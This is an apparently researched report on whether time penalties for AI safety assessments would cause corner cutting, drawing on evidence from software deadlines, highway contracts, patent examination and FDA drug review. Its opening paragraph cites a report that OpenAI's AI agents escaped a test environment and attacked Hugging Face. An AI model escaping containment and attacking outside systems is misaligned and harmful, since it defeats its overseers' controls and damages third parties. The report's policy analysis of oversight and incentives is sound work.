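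Mills (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI employees who know what releasing the companies' newest models would mean still fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety. The companies have accepted some delays, however. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company may "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and pointed to training it had delayed to improve security. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After an incident like that, a developer may judge L in the inequality to be very large.

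A company can also benefit from using a model internally before selling it. According to Fortune, OpenAI gets over three days' worth of research from its AI agents for each day its staff researchers work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's stock-market filing to mean that it will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. If a release condition covers only public sale, the company keeps this internal benefit while it waits. Extending the condition to internal use would make the company give up more by waiting, and so increase the temptation to declare the safety work finished.

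Holmstrom and Milgrom's work suggests one way to reduce that temptation. They find that when good performance is hard to measure, forbidding a competing activity can be better than rewarding the desired one. For instance, many offices ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit on their length. Banning a model's release for a fixed period would remove the developer's gain from finishing its tests early, but a ban that ends when the developer declares them complete would not.

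### Austin's model of software deadlines

Tighter deadlines might sometimes improve software quality, according to a model in Robert Austin's 2001 paper *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*. The developers in the model care about their product but fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers. Managers often try to help such developers by adding slack, meaning time beyond the best estimate. In the model, slack does not always preserve quality, and aggressive deadlines can eliminate shortcuts.

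*Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a press release from INFORMS, the society that published Austin's paper, describes the kind of shortcut he had in mind. A team that was running late with software for a new factory chose a solution it knew would eventually crash the system, by which time the team's role would be less obvious. The team met its deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

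The model has two programmers who report to the same manager. Each has a probability p of receiving an impossible deadline and doesn't know whether the other has one too. A programmer with an impossible deadline must either admit the delay and do good work, or take a shortcut that the manager cannot detect. Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, set out the three costs involved:

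- C is the career cost to a programmer who is late when the other is not.
- Q₁ is the cost to each programmer if one of them takes a shortcut, because poor software damages the company's image.
- Q₂ is the cost to each if both do.

Austin assumes that C is the largest and Q₁ the smallest. Suppose C is 4 and Q₁ is 2, and a programmer with an impossible deadline expects the other programmer to be honest. If p is 40 percent, there is a 60 percent chance that the other programmer has a workable deadline and finishes on time. Admitting the delay then has an expected career cost of 2.4, which is more than the 2 for a shortcut, so the programmer takes the shortcut. If p is 60 percent, the other programmer is more likely to be late too, and being late carries less stigma. The expected career cost falls to 1.6, so the programmer admits the delay. The change comes at p = 1 − Q₁/C, which is 50 percent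 in this case.

This explains why giving a team more time can lead to more shortcuts. If the extra time cuts the share of tasks with impossible deadlines from 40 percent to 20 percent, the number of shortcuts also halves. But if it cuts that share from 60 percent to 40 percent, the team goes from taking no shortcuts to taking them on 40 percent of its tasks.

Even above the threshold, the programmers may not be honest. If each expects the other to take shortcuts, neither wants to be the only one to admit a delay, so both may keep taking shortcuts. Austin's prediction depends on them settling on honesty because it is better for both.

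Basten and colleagues tested the model on students at a German university. In one experiment, 48 students made abstract choices for small payments, and in another, 124 did simple web programming tasks. The researchers used the costs from the example above, so under the model, shortcuts should have disappeared once impossible deadlines reached 50 percent. The last column below shows shortcuts as a share of all tasks, calculated from their reported totals.

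| Experiment | Chance of an impossible deadline | Impossible deadlines where students chose quality | Shortcuts as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract choices | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Abstract choices | 60% | 58% | 25% |
| Abstract choices | 75% | 56% | 33% |
| Abstract choices | 90% | 79% | 19% |
| Programming | 40% | 43% | 26% |
| Programming | 50% | 55% | 24% |
| Programming | 70% | 63% | 27% |
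| Programming | 90% | 60% | 36% |

Basten and colleagues conclude that the results support Austin's general idea, although the real threshold is higher than the theoretical one. Students chose quality more often when impossible deadlines were very common. But they also faced more of them, and a manager should care about the total number of shortcuts. In the programming experiment, that total was highest under the most pressure. In the abstract experiment, it fell clearly only when 90 percent of deadlines were impossible, a rate Basten and colleagues concede might be unworkable. The experiments therefore offer little support for setting harsh deadlines to protect quality.

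### Whether Austin's assumptions fit AI safety teams

Austin's result depends on lateness doing less harm to a programmer's career when others are late too. A fine for lateness stays the same however many of a developer's competitors also miss their deadlines. If every late programmer in the example also paid a fine of 1, admitting a delay would be better for them than taking a shortcut only when at least 75 percent of deadlines were impossible. With a fine above 2, a shortcut would always be better for them, so tighter deadlines would only create more occasions for shortcuts.

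The stigma may exist inside an AI company, where an evaluator who asks for two more weeks could look slow beside colleagues who finished on time. Safety staff probably also care about quality, as Austin assumes. But Q₁ includes only harm that the staff or their employer feel. If they cared little about harm to the public, so that Q₁ was 0.2 instead of 2, staff would be honest only if 95 percent of deadlines were impossible to meet.

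The programmers in Austin's model also have fewer options than a real team, because they cannot work nights, bring in help or negotiate the schedule. Basten and colleagues think the model is less likely to apply where team members collaborate closely and talk often, because its programmers do not know each other's deadlines. An AI developer that can assign more staff or computing power to an evaluation has another way to meet the deadline without lowering quality.

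On the blog The Shape of Code, Derek Jones argues that the model has no practical use because nobody can estimate its costs and probabilities well. He still takes from it the ideas that regular code reviews would make a lone shortcut easier to detect and that managers could reduce the penalty for admitting a delay, although developers might then ask for more time whenever they could. An outside review of safety tests would similarly make shortcuts easier to detect, whereas Austin assumes they stay hidden.

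Austin's advice to separate planning estimates from deadlines transfers more easily. He recommends that managers plan around a generous estimate but give staff an earlier target that few of them regularly meet. An AI company could do this with internal goals that carry no fine, much as Anthropic uses the dates in its roadmap to get departments moving. A legislature would have more trouble. If it fined developers for missing a date it expected most of them to miss, developers could avoid the fine by taking undetected shortcuts, while those that took the time to work carefully would have to pay it.

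## What time penalties did in highway construction

State highway departments charge contractors for late roadwork, and many also pay bonuses for finishing early. Contractors respond mainly by finishing sooner, and daily records from Minnesota show that they work longer hours to do it. There is much less evidence about quality, because most studies measured time and cost on the assumption that inspectors would catch bad work. The best direct test, from Kentucky, found slightly less dense asphalt on projects with time incentives and little difference in most other respects.

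### Charging for late days or for every day

Bajari and Lewis (2009), in *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, studied more than 1,300 contracts that California's transportation department, Caltrans, awarded between 2003 and 2008. Under a standard contract, the lowest bidder won, had to finish within a number of working days that a Caltrans engineer had estimated, and owed liquidated damages for each day beyond that. Caltrans calculated the daily charge with this formula:

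Daily charge = (percentage × engineer's cost estimate ÷ engineer's estimate of days) + cost of the resident engineer's office

The percentage ranged from 10 to 20, depending on the type and size of the contract. At 15 percent, a $20 million project with a 300-day limit would carry a charge of $10,000 a day plus office costs. The formula does not account for traffic, so delay on a crowded commuter route could cost a contractor no more than delay on a quiet road. Bajari and Lewis give the example of US 101 in Silicon Valley, which carries 175,000 commuters a day. If roadwork delayed each commuter by half an hour each way, and their time was worth $10 an hour, the delay would cost them $1.75 million a day. The charge under a standard contract never exceeded $40,000 a day.

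For some larger projects, Caltrans used A+B bidding, in which a bid's score is its price (A) plus the number of days the firm promises (B) multiplied by a set dollar value per day. The lowest score wins. Suppose each day counts for $15,000. One firm bids $20 million and 200 days, for a score of $23 million. A second bids $19.5 million and 250 days, for a score of $23.25 million. The first firm wins, although its price is higher. Caltrans pays it $20 million, and the 200 days it bid become its deadline.

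The two designs create different incentives. A charge that starts only after the deadline acts as a quota, because the contractor pays no damages for days used before the deadline and the full charge for each day after it. If the deadline is day 300, a firm that could cheaply finish in 220 days and a firm that would struggle to finish in 290 will both tend to aim for day 300.

A+B bidding acts as a tax on each day of construction. If the daily value is $15,000, a contractor that adds a day to its bid must cut its price by $15,000 to keep the same score, so it speeds up until saving another day would cost more than that. Firms that can work quickly at low cost promise earlier dates than slower firms. If the daily value equals the cost of delay to commuters, each firm has a reason to choose the date that is best for itself and commuters combined.

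A fine for late safety work resembles the standard contract, since a developer that owes a risk assessment by June 30 owes no fine whether it finishes on June 10 or June 30. Finishing a highway on the later date keeps commuters in traffic for another twenty days, but the same leeway may be an advantage for safety work. A team that is ahead of schedule can use the spare days for more tests, which it would have to pay for if every day had a price.

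### The one-day bids

In some of its first A+B contracts, Caltrans set the daily charge for finishing late below the value it gave each day when scoring bids. Contractors responded by promising to finish in one day.

Suppose a day still counts for $15,000 in the score but the late charge is only $10,000 a day, and the second firm still plans to take 250 days. If it promises to finish in one day, it will be 249 days late and owe $2.49 million. It can add that sum to its price, bid $21.99 million, and still score about $22 million, which beats the honest rival's $23 million. This works because each day cut from the promise takes $15,000 off the firm's score and adds only $10,000 in late charges.

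Contractors gamed the score without having to falsify a record, and the promised date no longer indicated when the road would open. In later contracts Caltrans set the late charge equal to the value of a day in the score, so a false promise was no longer profitable. A government agency that chose an AI supplier partly on how soon it promised a risk assessment would face the same problem if an early promise was worth more to the supplier than the penalty for breaking it.

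### What faster work cost and saved in California

Bajari and Lewis compared contracts in the five Caltrans districts that used A+B bidding with some frequency. These districts awarded 603 standard contracts and 79 A+B contracts. The A+B projects were larger, with an average cost estimate of $22 million compared with $5 million for the standard projects, so a simple comparison of prices would have been misleading.

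To build a fairer comparison, Bajari and Lewis asked officials how they chose projects for A+B bidding. Most districts said they used it when a project would cost more than $5 million and delay would cost commuters more than $5,000 a day. The San Francisco Bay Area district used it for projects of more than 100 days. Bajari and Lewis selected standard contracts that met the size rules. They dropped projects above $90 million and bridge resurfacing, which almost always used A+B bidding. That left 95 standard contracts and 66 A+B contracts with similar costs and types of work. The A+B projects were still on busier roads and had tighter limits on lane closures, and the researchers adjusted for both differences statistically.

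On average, winning A+B bidders promised to finish in about 60 percent of the days the engineer had estimated. Bajari and Lewis valued the time this saved commuters at about $6.4 million per contract. Winning bids were 7 to 11 percent, or about $1.5 million, higher than they would have been under standard contracts. Matching each A+B contract with its closest standard counterpart gave a similar or slightly larger estimate of the increase.

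The $6.4 million estimate is probably too high. It counts every day between the engineer's estimate and the winning bidder's promised completion time as a day saved, but contractors on standard projects also tended to finish early. On 47 completed projects, they used an average of 178 of the 194 days allowed, about 8 percent fewer. Allowing for that would cut the gain by about a fifth, to roughly $5 million. Bajari and Lewis also put the cost of delay at more than three times the average daily value that Caltrans used in its auctions, even though they considered their traffic assumptions conservative. If the cost of delay were a third of their estimate and the time saving were also reduced, the gain would be about $1.7 million, only slightly more than the increase in price.

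Other states also report faster completion. *Incentive/Disincentive Provisions in Highway Contracts* (Arditi, Khisty and Yasamis, 1997) studied Illinois contracts that pay a bonus for each day early and charge for each day late, and found that most finished on time or sooner, usually at a higher cost. *Evaluation of Current Incentive/Disincentive Procedures in Construction* (Rister and Wang, 2004), a study for Kentucky's highway department, reports from the Illinois data that all 28 projects with these clauses finished early, compared with 41 percent of the 29 projects without them.

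Generous deadlines may explain some of that difference. Florida based its deadlines on how fast an average contractor works, so a good contractor could earn a bonus with little or no extra effort. According to Rister and Wang, Florida later cut its contract times by 20 percent without causing major delays. A contractor with that much slack can finish early without hurrying, so good quality on such a project is weak evidence that time pressure is harmless.

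### Why moderate charges bought most of the time

The first few days are usually cheap to save, because the contractor only has to remove spare time from its schedule. Saving more requires larger crews, longer shifts or rush orders. Bajari and Lewis estimated how quickly the cost rises by comparing the number of days contractors promised in auctions that put different values on a day. They found that the cost of saving one more day rises roughly with the cube of the days already saved.

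If the tenth day saved costs the contractor $1,000, the twentieth would cost about $8,000. Facing a charge of $1,000 a day, the contractor would save ten days at a total cost of about $2,500. Facing a charge of $8,000 a day, it would save twenty days at a total cost of about $40,000, which is sixteen times as much for twice the time saved.

Bajari and Lewis used the estimate to simulate other policies for about 620 contracts. In the table, the net gain is the value to commuters minus the contractors' cost of working faster.

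| Policy | Time taken, as a share of the engineer's days | Average cost of speeding up | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing A+B contracts only | 69% | $474,000 | $359 million |
| A+B on every contract, at the full cost of delay | 64% | $372,000 | $1.52 billion |
| A+B on every contract, at a tenth of the cost of delay | 78% | $44,000 | $1.20 billion |
| Deadlines 10% shorter, with existing late charges | 90% | $5,000 | $373 million |

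Charging contractors a tenth of the cost of delay would have produced almost four-fifths of the gain from charging the full cost, at about an eighth of the cost to contractors. Even cutting every deadline by 10 percent would have done slightly better than the existing program, because it would have removed slack from hundreds of projects instead of putting heavy pressure on a few.

These figures come from simulations that depend on the estimated cost curve. The estimate became statistically significant only after Bajari and Lewis adjusted for differences among firms, districts, years and types of work. When they tried a much steeper curve, however, the case for small charges became stronger. A journal version, Lewis and Bajari's *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives* (2011), gives a lower figure of $1.14 billion for switching every contract to the efficient A+B design.

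A moderate charge also gives contractors less reason to skimp on the work, which the model leaves out. A contractor has little reason to skimp if it only has to remove idle time, but much more if saving the twentieth day costs it $8,000. If safety assessments have a similar cost curve, a small charge might get a neglected report finished, while a large one might push developers to cut back on testing. Nobody has estimated that curve for AI developers.

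### How Minnesota contractors caught up

The California study shows when contractors finished but not how they did it. *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011) uses better data, from 466 road and bridge contracts in Minnesota between 1996 and 2005. State engineers recorded the weather, delays and hours worked each day. A typical contract was worth $1.2 million and lasted about 37 working days.

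In Lewis and Bajari's model, a contractor hires its crew and equipment and then discovers how much work the project really needs. It can respond only by changing the hours worked per day. Longer days raise wages but let it return rented equipment sooner. The contractor's choice depends on s̄, the number of hours a day it would need to work to finish on time:

- If s̄ is below √(rK/bL), it works √(rK/bL) hours and finishes early.
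- If s̄ is between √(rK/bL) and √((rK + c)/bL), it works exactly s̄ hours and finishes on time.
- If s̄ is higher still, it works √((rK + c)/bL) hours and finishes late.

Here rK is the daily cost of equipment, c is the daily late charge, L is the crew size, and b is how much the hourly wage rises with each extra hour in the working day.

Suppose rK is $6,400, bL is $100 and c, the daily late charge, is $3,600. The contractor will then work between 8 and 10 hours a day. If it has 40 days to do a job that needs 320 hours, it works 8 hours a day and finishes on time. If bad ground raises the job to 380 hours, it works 9.5 hours a day and still finishes on time. At 440 hours it would need 11-hour days, which cost more than they save, so it works 10 hours a day, finishes four days late and owes $14,400. If the late charge were $8,000 a day, the maximum would rise to 12 hours, and the contractor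 would work the 11-hour days and finish on time.

The Minnesota records mostly fit this account. When a project needed more work than its size and other features predicted, the contractor worked longer days. About 11 percent of projects finished exactly on the deadline, which would be unlikely if contractors ignored it, while 55 percent finished early and 34 percent finished late. The projects that finished exactly on time faced larger late charges relative to their length than the other projects.

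These contractors responded to deadlines by adding resources, and larger incentives can produce greater efforts. After an explosion damaged a ramp between two highways near San Francisco, the firm C.C. Myers repaired it in 17 days instead of the expected 50 by working around the clock in 12-hour shifts and using a steel supplier that made the girders quickly. A Houston contractor earned a $450,000 bonus for finishing 90 days early, but said only about $100,000 of it was profit because the rest had paid for the faster work.

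Lewis and Bajari also checked whether contractors met deadlines by persuading engineers to excuse more days. Minnesota's engineers do not count days when bad weather or a design error makes work difficult. The share of excused days was about the same whether projects finished early, on time or late. Some engineers excused more days than others, but Lewis and Bajari found no sign that contractors used excused days to finish just within the deadline.

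The state collected damages on only 24 percent of late projects, since engineers often waived them once drivers could use the road safely. According to a survey that Rister and Wang cite, Maryland had never collected a late charge under its incentive contracts, because changes to the construction plans gave contractors grounds to dispute it. In Minnesota, the contractors who finished on time may have had stricter engineers and worked harder because they did not expect a waiver.

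Lewis and Bajari estimated that Minnesota's late charges produced a gain of only about $26,000 per contract, compared with having no time incentives. Charging contractors for every day of work, at a tenth of the cost of delay to traffic, would have raised the gain to $267,000. Contractors may demand a higher price when a daily charge exposes them to bad luck, but the standard deviation of their payments would have been only about $12,000, or 1 percent of a typical contract. An AI developer's exposure could be much larger, because it may not know how long an unfamiliar safety problem will take to solve.

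### Contract violations on completed projects

The California and Minnesota studies both assume that working faster did not lower quality. Bajari and Lewis assume that Caltrans's engineers, who check materials at random and compare the work with the plans, can ensure that the finished road meets specifications. They add that bonds limit the contractor's incentive to skimp. In the Minnesota study, Lewis and Bajari acknowledge Holmstrom and Milgrom's point that a contractor may sacrifice quality to save time, but consider it less of a concern on highways because the state employs an engineer to inspect the work.

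Bajari and Lewis made one check on the assumption by comparing how much Caltrans deducted from contractors' payments for violations such as late completion or work that failed to meet specifications. Among completed projects, deductions averaged $4,635 on 47 standard contracts and $35,308 on 40 A+B contracts. After they adjusted for size, traffic and other differences, the gap was about $19,000 and not statistically significant. They concluded that the two types of contract performed comparably.

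The data fit that conclusion, but the comparison had so few projects and such variable deductions that it could easily have missed a real increase in bad work. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from about $23,000 less in deductions on A+B contracts to $62,000 more. The comparison could also have shown an increase where there was none, because deductions include late charges, which were higher on A+B contracts.

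A more basic limit of this check is that Caltrans can deduct money only for violations its engineers find, so a contractor that hid all its poor work would have no deductions. Bajari and Lewis also cite *Time-Related Incentive and Disincentive Provisions in Highway Construction Contracts* (Fick, Cackler and colleagues, 2010), which compared 22 contracts with time incentives to 455 ordinary ones in the same state. It found no statistically significant difference in quality deductions or adjustments, but 22 contracts are too few to rule out a modest difference.

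### Pavement tests in Kentucky

Rister and Wang measured quality more directly by comparing laboratory and field tests of asphalt from 26 Kentucky projects with time incentives and 25 without. The state already used these tests to adjust contractors' pay, so each test had ranges of results that earned a bonus or a penalty.

| Measure | With time incentives | Without time incentives |
|---|---|---|
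| Density samples in the penalty range | 18.6% | 13.5% |
| Density samples in the bonus range | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Asphalt content samples in the penalty range | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Air void samples in the penalty range | 10.9% | 9.7% |
| Samples with too little space between the stones | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Average pay for smoothness, relative to the standard rate | 108.5% | 107.5% |
| Projects that earned a materials bonus overall | 80% | 56% |

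Density was slightly lower on projects with time incentives, averaging 93.07 percent compared with 93.17 percent, and it varied more. Asphalt content also varied more, although almost all samples were acceptable. Rister and Wang found no significant difference in air voids or smoothness. They conclude that quality was not suffering and point out that even a trivial difference can be statistically significant with thousands of samples.

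The average difference in density is tiny, but the share of samples poor enough for a penalty was more than a third higher on projects with time incentives. Hurrying could plausibly lower density, which depends on how thoroughly the crew compacts the asphalt with rollers. This is the closest the highway evidence comes to a measured example of corner cutting, but it is weak. The 9,567 density samples came from only 51 projects, and samples from one project share a crew and equipment, so a few bad projects could account for the gap. The work also differed somewhat, since many of the projects with time incentives widened busy interstates, while more of the others repaired existing pavement.

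The higher rate of materials bonuses on projects with time incentives is evidence against corner cutting, but it has the same weaknesses. Kentucky may have used time incentives on important projects that attracted better contractors. With about 25 projects in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

Kentucky's contractors had far more to gain from speed than from good materials. The largest time bonus was $5.3 million, and the largest materials bonus on a project with time incentives was $95,000. If contractors had been willing and able to freely sacrifice the quality of materials for speed, the test results should have been much worse. One likely reason they weren't is that contractors knew the state would cut samples from the finished road and measure their density.

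The Kentucky results come almost entirely from bonuses. Between 1999 and 2002 the state paid about $10.9 million for early completion on roughly 32 projects and collected $21,500 in late charges. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model treats bonuses and charges alike. But if firms work harder to avoid a loss than to earn a gain, fines for late safety work might create a stronger incentive to sacrifice quality than Kentucky's bonuses did.

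The tests also do not show how long the roads lasted. Rister and Wang could not say how lower density would affect a road's lifespan, because almost none of the state's pavements made to the same modern mix design had yet reached their first major repair.

### Crashes at road works

Time incentives could also endanger the public during construction, for example if crews set up lane closures too quickly. But they could make roads safer by shortening the work. In *Transportation Construction Work-Zone Safety Impact on Time-Related Incentive Contracting Projects*, Pyeon and Kim (2017) used police records to count crashes at California sites before, during and after construction.

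At 19 sites with time incentives, the average number of crashes was 4.3 before the work, 5.6 during it and 4.2 afterward. At 13 other sites, the averages were 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4. None of the changes was statistically significant, and Pyeon and Kim report no adverse effect on safety. They also say their sample was too small and that a better study would need at least 30 projects of each type.

Crashes rose about 30 percent during construction at the incentive sites, but this study is not enough to determine whether the increase reflects chance or a real danger. The sites ranged from a $181,900 resurfacing job to a $215 million earthquake-proofing project, so crash numbers varied enormously. Pyeon and Kim tested each group separately and did not test whether crashes rose more at the incentive sites than at the others. They did not detect harm, but that is much weaker than evidence that no harm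 occurred.

A study of 20 incentive projects in Missouri provides even less information about safety. Sun, Mackley and Edara estimated in *Programmatic Examination of Missouri Incentive/Disincentive Contracts for Mitigating Work Zone Traffic Impacts* that road users saved about $5.30 for every dollar of incentive. They included the cost of crashes but calculated it from published data instead of counting crashes at the sites, so their method would not have detected any increase in crashes caused by hurried crews.

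### What agencies and contractors reported

Several reassuring statements about quality come from surveys. Rister and Wang cite an earlier survey of 39 states in which none thought time incentives had harmed quality, and some thought they had improved it. Fick and colleagues worked with six state transportation departments and 12 contractors, promising them anonymity, and also surveyed highway agencies more widely. Of the 32 agencies that answered, five had seen defects that they blamed on hurrying to meet a time incentive. Some field staff in Minnesota believed that quality had fallen on A+B projects.

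These answers are useful as warnings, but an agency that has seen no defects may not have looked for them. Agencies also choose to use time incentives and may want to defend that choice. They were more willing to admit higher costs, which over 80 percent reported.

In longer interviews, 42 construction professionals agreed strongly that contractors worked longer hours under time incentives, which fits the Minnesota records. On average they thought that quality was unaffected, but most of the contractors' own field staff, a group of only four, saw a slight decline. Fick and colleagues suggest that people who build a road know about blemishes that meet the specification and that nobody else would notice. A contract does not measure that kind of quality.

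## Schedule pressure and defect rates

Tight deadlines usually make people work faster, and often worse. The best measurements come from software, where rushed testers find more faults per hour but fewer in total. Construction research explains how hurrying might cause defects, but it relies heavily on the opinions of site staff. Few studies in either field look at financial penalties, so the research shows how hurrying affects quality but not how much a fine would make people hurry.

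### From a late schedule to a defect

*Effects of Schedule Pressure on Construction Performance* (Nepal, Park and Son, 2006) describes how schedule pressure could cause mounting problems on a building site. When a project falls behind, the manager allows less time for each task. Crews work longer hours and take shorter breaks, which helps at first but tires them. They do jobs out of sequence or start before they have all the information they need. Some cut corners on purpose, and others make mistakes. Crews then have to redo the faulty work, which delays the project further and adds to the pressure.

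To test this account, the researchers gave questionnaires to 194 managers, engineers and supervisors at 38 sites in Singapore, and 102 replied. On a scale from 1 to 5, people under normal pressure rated the quality of work 3.64 on average, and people under very high pressure rated it 3.15. The differences in these ratings between pressure levels met the researchers' 10 percent threshold for statistical significance but not the more common 5 percent one (p = 0.084). Pressure accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in quality ratings. Ratings of speed and productivity hardly differed between pressure levels.

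The survey also asked people who had worked under high or very high pressure about each link in the chain:

| Statement | Disagree | Slightly agree | Agree or strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure increases out-of-sequence work | 13% | 22% | 65% |
| Very high pressure creates more defects | 1% | 32% | 67% |
| Workers cut corners as pressure rises | 39% | 31% | 31% |
| Workers lose motivation under greater pressure | 34% | 42% | 24% |
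| Some pressure raises productivity | 5% | 15% | 79% |
| High pressure lowers productivity | 24% | 42% | 35% |

Respondents blamed pressure for defects much more readily than they said that workers cut corners. Many of the defects may therefore come from disorganization and honest mistakes, although supervisors may not notice corner cutting or may not want to admit it. The answers also lean toward agreement because the scale had no neutral option.

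A bigger problem is that the survey defined high pressure as being behind schedule or facing an earlier deadline. Sites with many defects tend to fall behind, so poor work could have caused the pressure instead of the other way round.

Bringing in more crews to catch up can also crowd a site until workers get in each other's way. The survey did not cover crowding. A similar problem in software is known as Brooks's law, after the engineer Fred Brooks, who wrote that adding people to a late project makes it later.

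### Long hours and accidents

Researchers have measured the effects of long hours on accidents more carefully than the effects on defects. *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours* (Matre, Skogstad and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 22 studies of injuries, accidents and near misses in several industries. In the more reliable studies, people who worked more than 12 hours a day had a 24 percent higher risk of such incidents than those who worked eight hours or less, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 11 to 40 percent. The estimated increase for weeks of more than 55 hours was also 24 percent, but that could be due to chance. Risk was almost unchanged for weeks of 41 to 54 hours, and for all days of more than eight hours taken together.

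Matre and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low, partly because none of the studies was a randomized trial. Findings for construction workers are also less reassuring about moderate overtime. *Work Schedule Irregularity and the Risk of Work-Related Injury*, a study of Korean manual workers, cites American research in which construction workers who worked more than 50 hours a week had about twice the odds of a severe injury. *Work‐related injuries and illnesses and their association with hour of work* reports that 82 percent of Oregon construction injury claims with a recorded time came from the first eight hours of work, but this doesn't show that later hours are safe, because far fewer people are still working then.

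Lost sleep is a plausible reason for the extra accidents. *The importance of extended working hours for work-related injuries* (Garde, 2021) notes that being awake for 18 hours impairs performance about as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent. A contractor that moves from eight-hour to ten-hour days probably adds less risk than one that moves to 14-hour days. But accidents are only a rough guide to defects, because most mistakes in a pavement or a risk assessment injure nobody at the time.

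### What rework costs

Rework means correcting work that doesn't meet the specification. Some earlier studies put its cost as high as 12.4 percent of a contract's value, but they relied on estimates and combined quality problems with change orders. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers' summary *How much does field rework in construction actually cost* (2026), the researcher Peter Love used one contractor's actual costs and found an average of 0.38 percent before completion. Projects ranged from 0.01 to 3.67 percent.

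The contractor had no figures for repairs after completion, but its quality managers thought they cost about as much as rework before completion, which would bring the average to 0.76 percent. Even this contractor had underreported its rework costs by 300 percent, so a buyer who relied on a builder's records could miss most of the cost.

If these figures are typical, the cost of rework gives a contractor little reason to slow down. On a $20 million project, rework at 0.38 percent would cost $76,000. If the late charge were $10,000 a day, finishing eight days sooner would save $80,000, which is more than the cost of doubling the rework done before completion. The figures do not separate rework caused by hurrying from rework caused by design errors or poor materials.

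Nepal and colleagues suggest that rework can in turn add to schedule pressure. ISHN's trade article *Deadlines can erode safety and promote risk taking* reports that controlling rework and delays mattered most in Han and colleagues' simulation of construction safety. A simulation depends on its assumptions, so it cannot establish how often this cycle occurs on real sites.

### When inspectors run short of time

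AI evaluators resemble inspectors more than builders, because their job is to find faults in other people's work. Patent examiners have a similar job. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through promotions that reduced their time for each application. With less time, examiners scrutinized applications less and granted more patents.

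IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) reports that, in data covering 1.4 million patent applications, examiners at a senior grade had a 29 percent higher grant rate than those at a junior grade. The researchers estimated that doubling examination times would cut the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. Following the same examiners over time provides much stronger evidence than a survey, although a promotion changes more than an examiner's time allowance.

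Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund drug reviews at the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars if it didn't review nine in ten drugs on time, which meant within six months for the most important ones.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals then bunched up before the deadline. For drugs with a six-month limit, the approval rate in the sixth month was eight times the rate in the fourth, a peak that did not exist before the law. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning (a prominent safety notice on the label) and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

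Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the safety findings. They report that the data contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. After correcting for both, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues also found no significant difference in the rate of black box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law.

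That second result is hard to reconcile with Carpenter and colleagues' finding. An FDA official quoted in Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* said the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. If those approvals were several times riskier, the overall rate of warnings should have risen. But the fees also paid for more staff, who may have improved other reviews. There is therefore good evidence that the deadlines changed when the FDA made decisions, but only weak evidence that they made drugs less safe.

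### Time pressure in software

Software development resembles AI evaluation more closely than construction does, and researchers have run experiments on it. Kuutila and colleagues counted nine papers in which time pressure reduced quality and three in which it improved quality. Seven papers found that pressure increased efficiency, two found that it helped only up to a point, and two found that it reduced efficiency. These counts include only papers that measured outcomes, not questionnaires.

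The table gives some of the results behind those totals.

| Work | Effect on speed or cost | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a program by hand | More faults found per hour | Fewer faults found in total |
| Reviewing written requirements | More faults found per hour | No significant change |
| Writing test cases | Better scores per hour | No significant change |
| Writing simple database queries | No significant change | Fewer correct queries |
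| Company projects on tight schedules | Higher cost | Less satisfied clients |
| Company projects with many tasks at once | Not measured | More defects |

In the last of these, the expected number of defects rose by 47 percent as measured pressure went from its lowest to its highest value.

The experiment on testing by hand involved 130 students. Rushed testers can find more faults per hour but fewer in total. Suppose an unhurried tester finds ten faults in ten hours and a rushed one finds six in four hours. The rushed tester finds 1.5 faults an hour instead of one, but leaves four more faults in the program. For a safety assessment, the number of faults left in the program matters more than how quickly testers find them.

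Adding testers could make up for the loss. The researchers estimated that several rushed testers working separately could find about as many faults as unhurried testers with 59 percent less effort, or 71 percent more faults with the same effort. Someone would have to remove the duplicate reports.

### Why the findings conflict

Differences in the amount of pressure explain part of the disagreement. A little urgency can keep people focused on essentials, but too much leaves no time for careful work. Kuutila and colleagues conclude that small to moderate pressure improves efficiency and that very high pressure brings no further benefit. In a survey of software teams, performance rose and then fell as pressure increased, but there was no decline in teams whose leaders were good at scheduling and pacing the work.

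The effect of time pressure also depends on the task. In a case study at a telecom company, time pressure was chosen as the root cause of 40 percent of defects overall, but of 70 percent of algorithm faults and only 17 percent of missing or wrong functions. The students who wrote database queries did not work faster under pressure, and the researchers suggested that they had no good way to speed up.

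Studies also stop measuring at different times, so experiments and simulations could differ about the same project and both be right. Most experiments end when the task does, so they record the hours saved. Simulations of whole projects usually assume that a compressed schedule takes more effort in total, because many of them include the later work of fixing mistakes.

Defect counts can also mislead, because a team that skips tests will find fewer faults before release, so its records may look better than those of a careful team. Self-reports may instead exaggerate the effect of schedule pressure, since people may blame the schedule for their own mistakes. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75 percent named time pressure as an obstacle, but that doesn't show how many faults it caused reviewers to miss.

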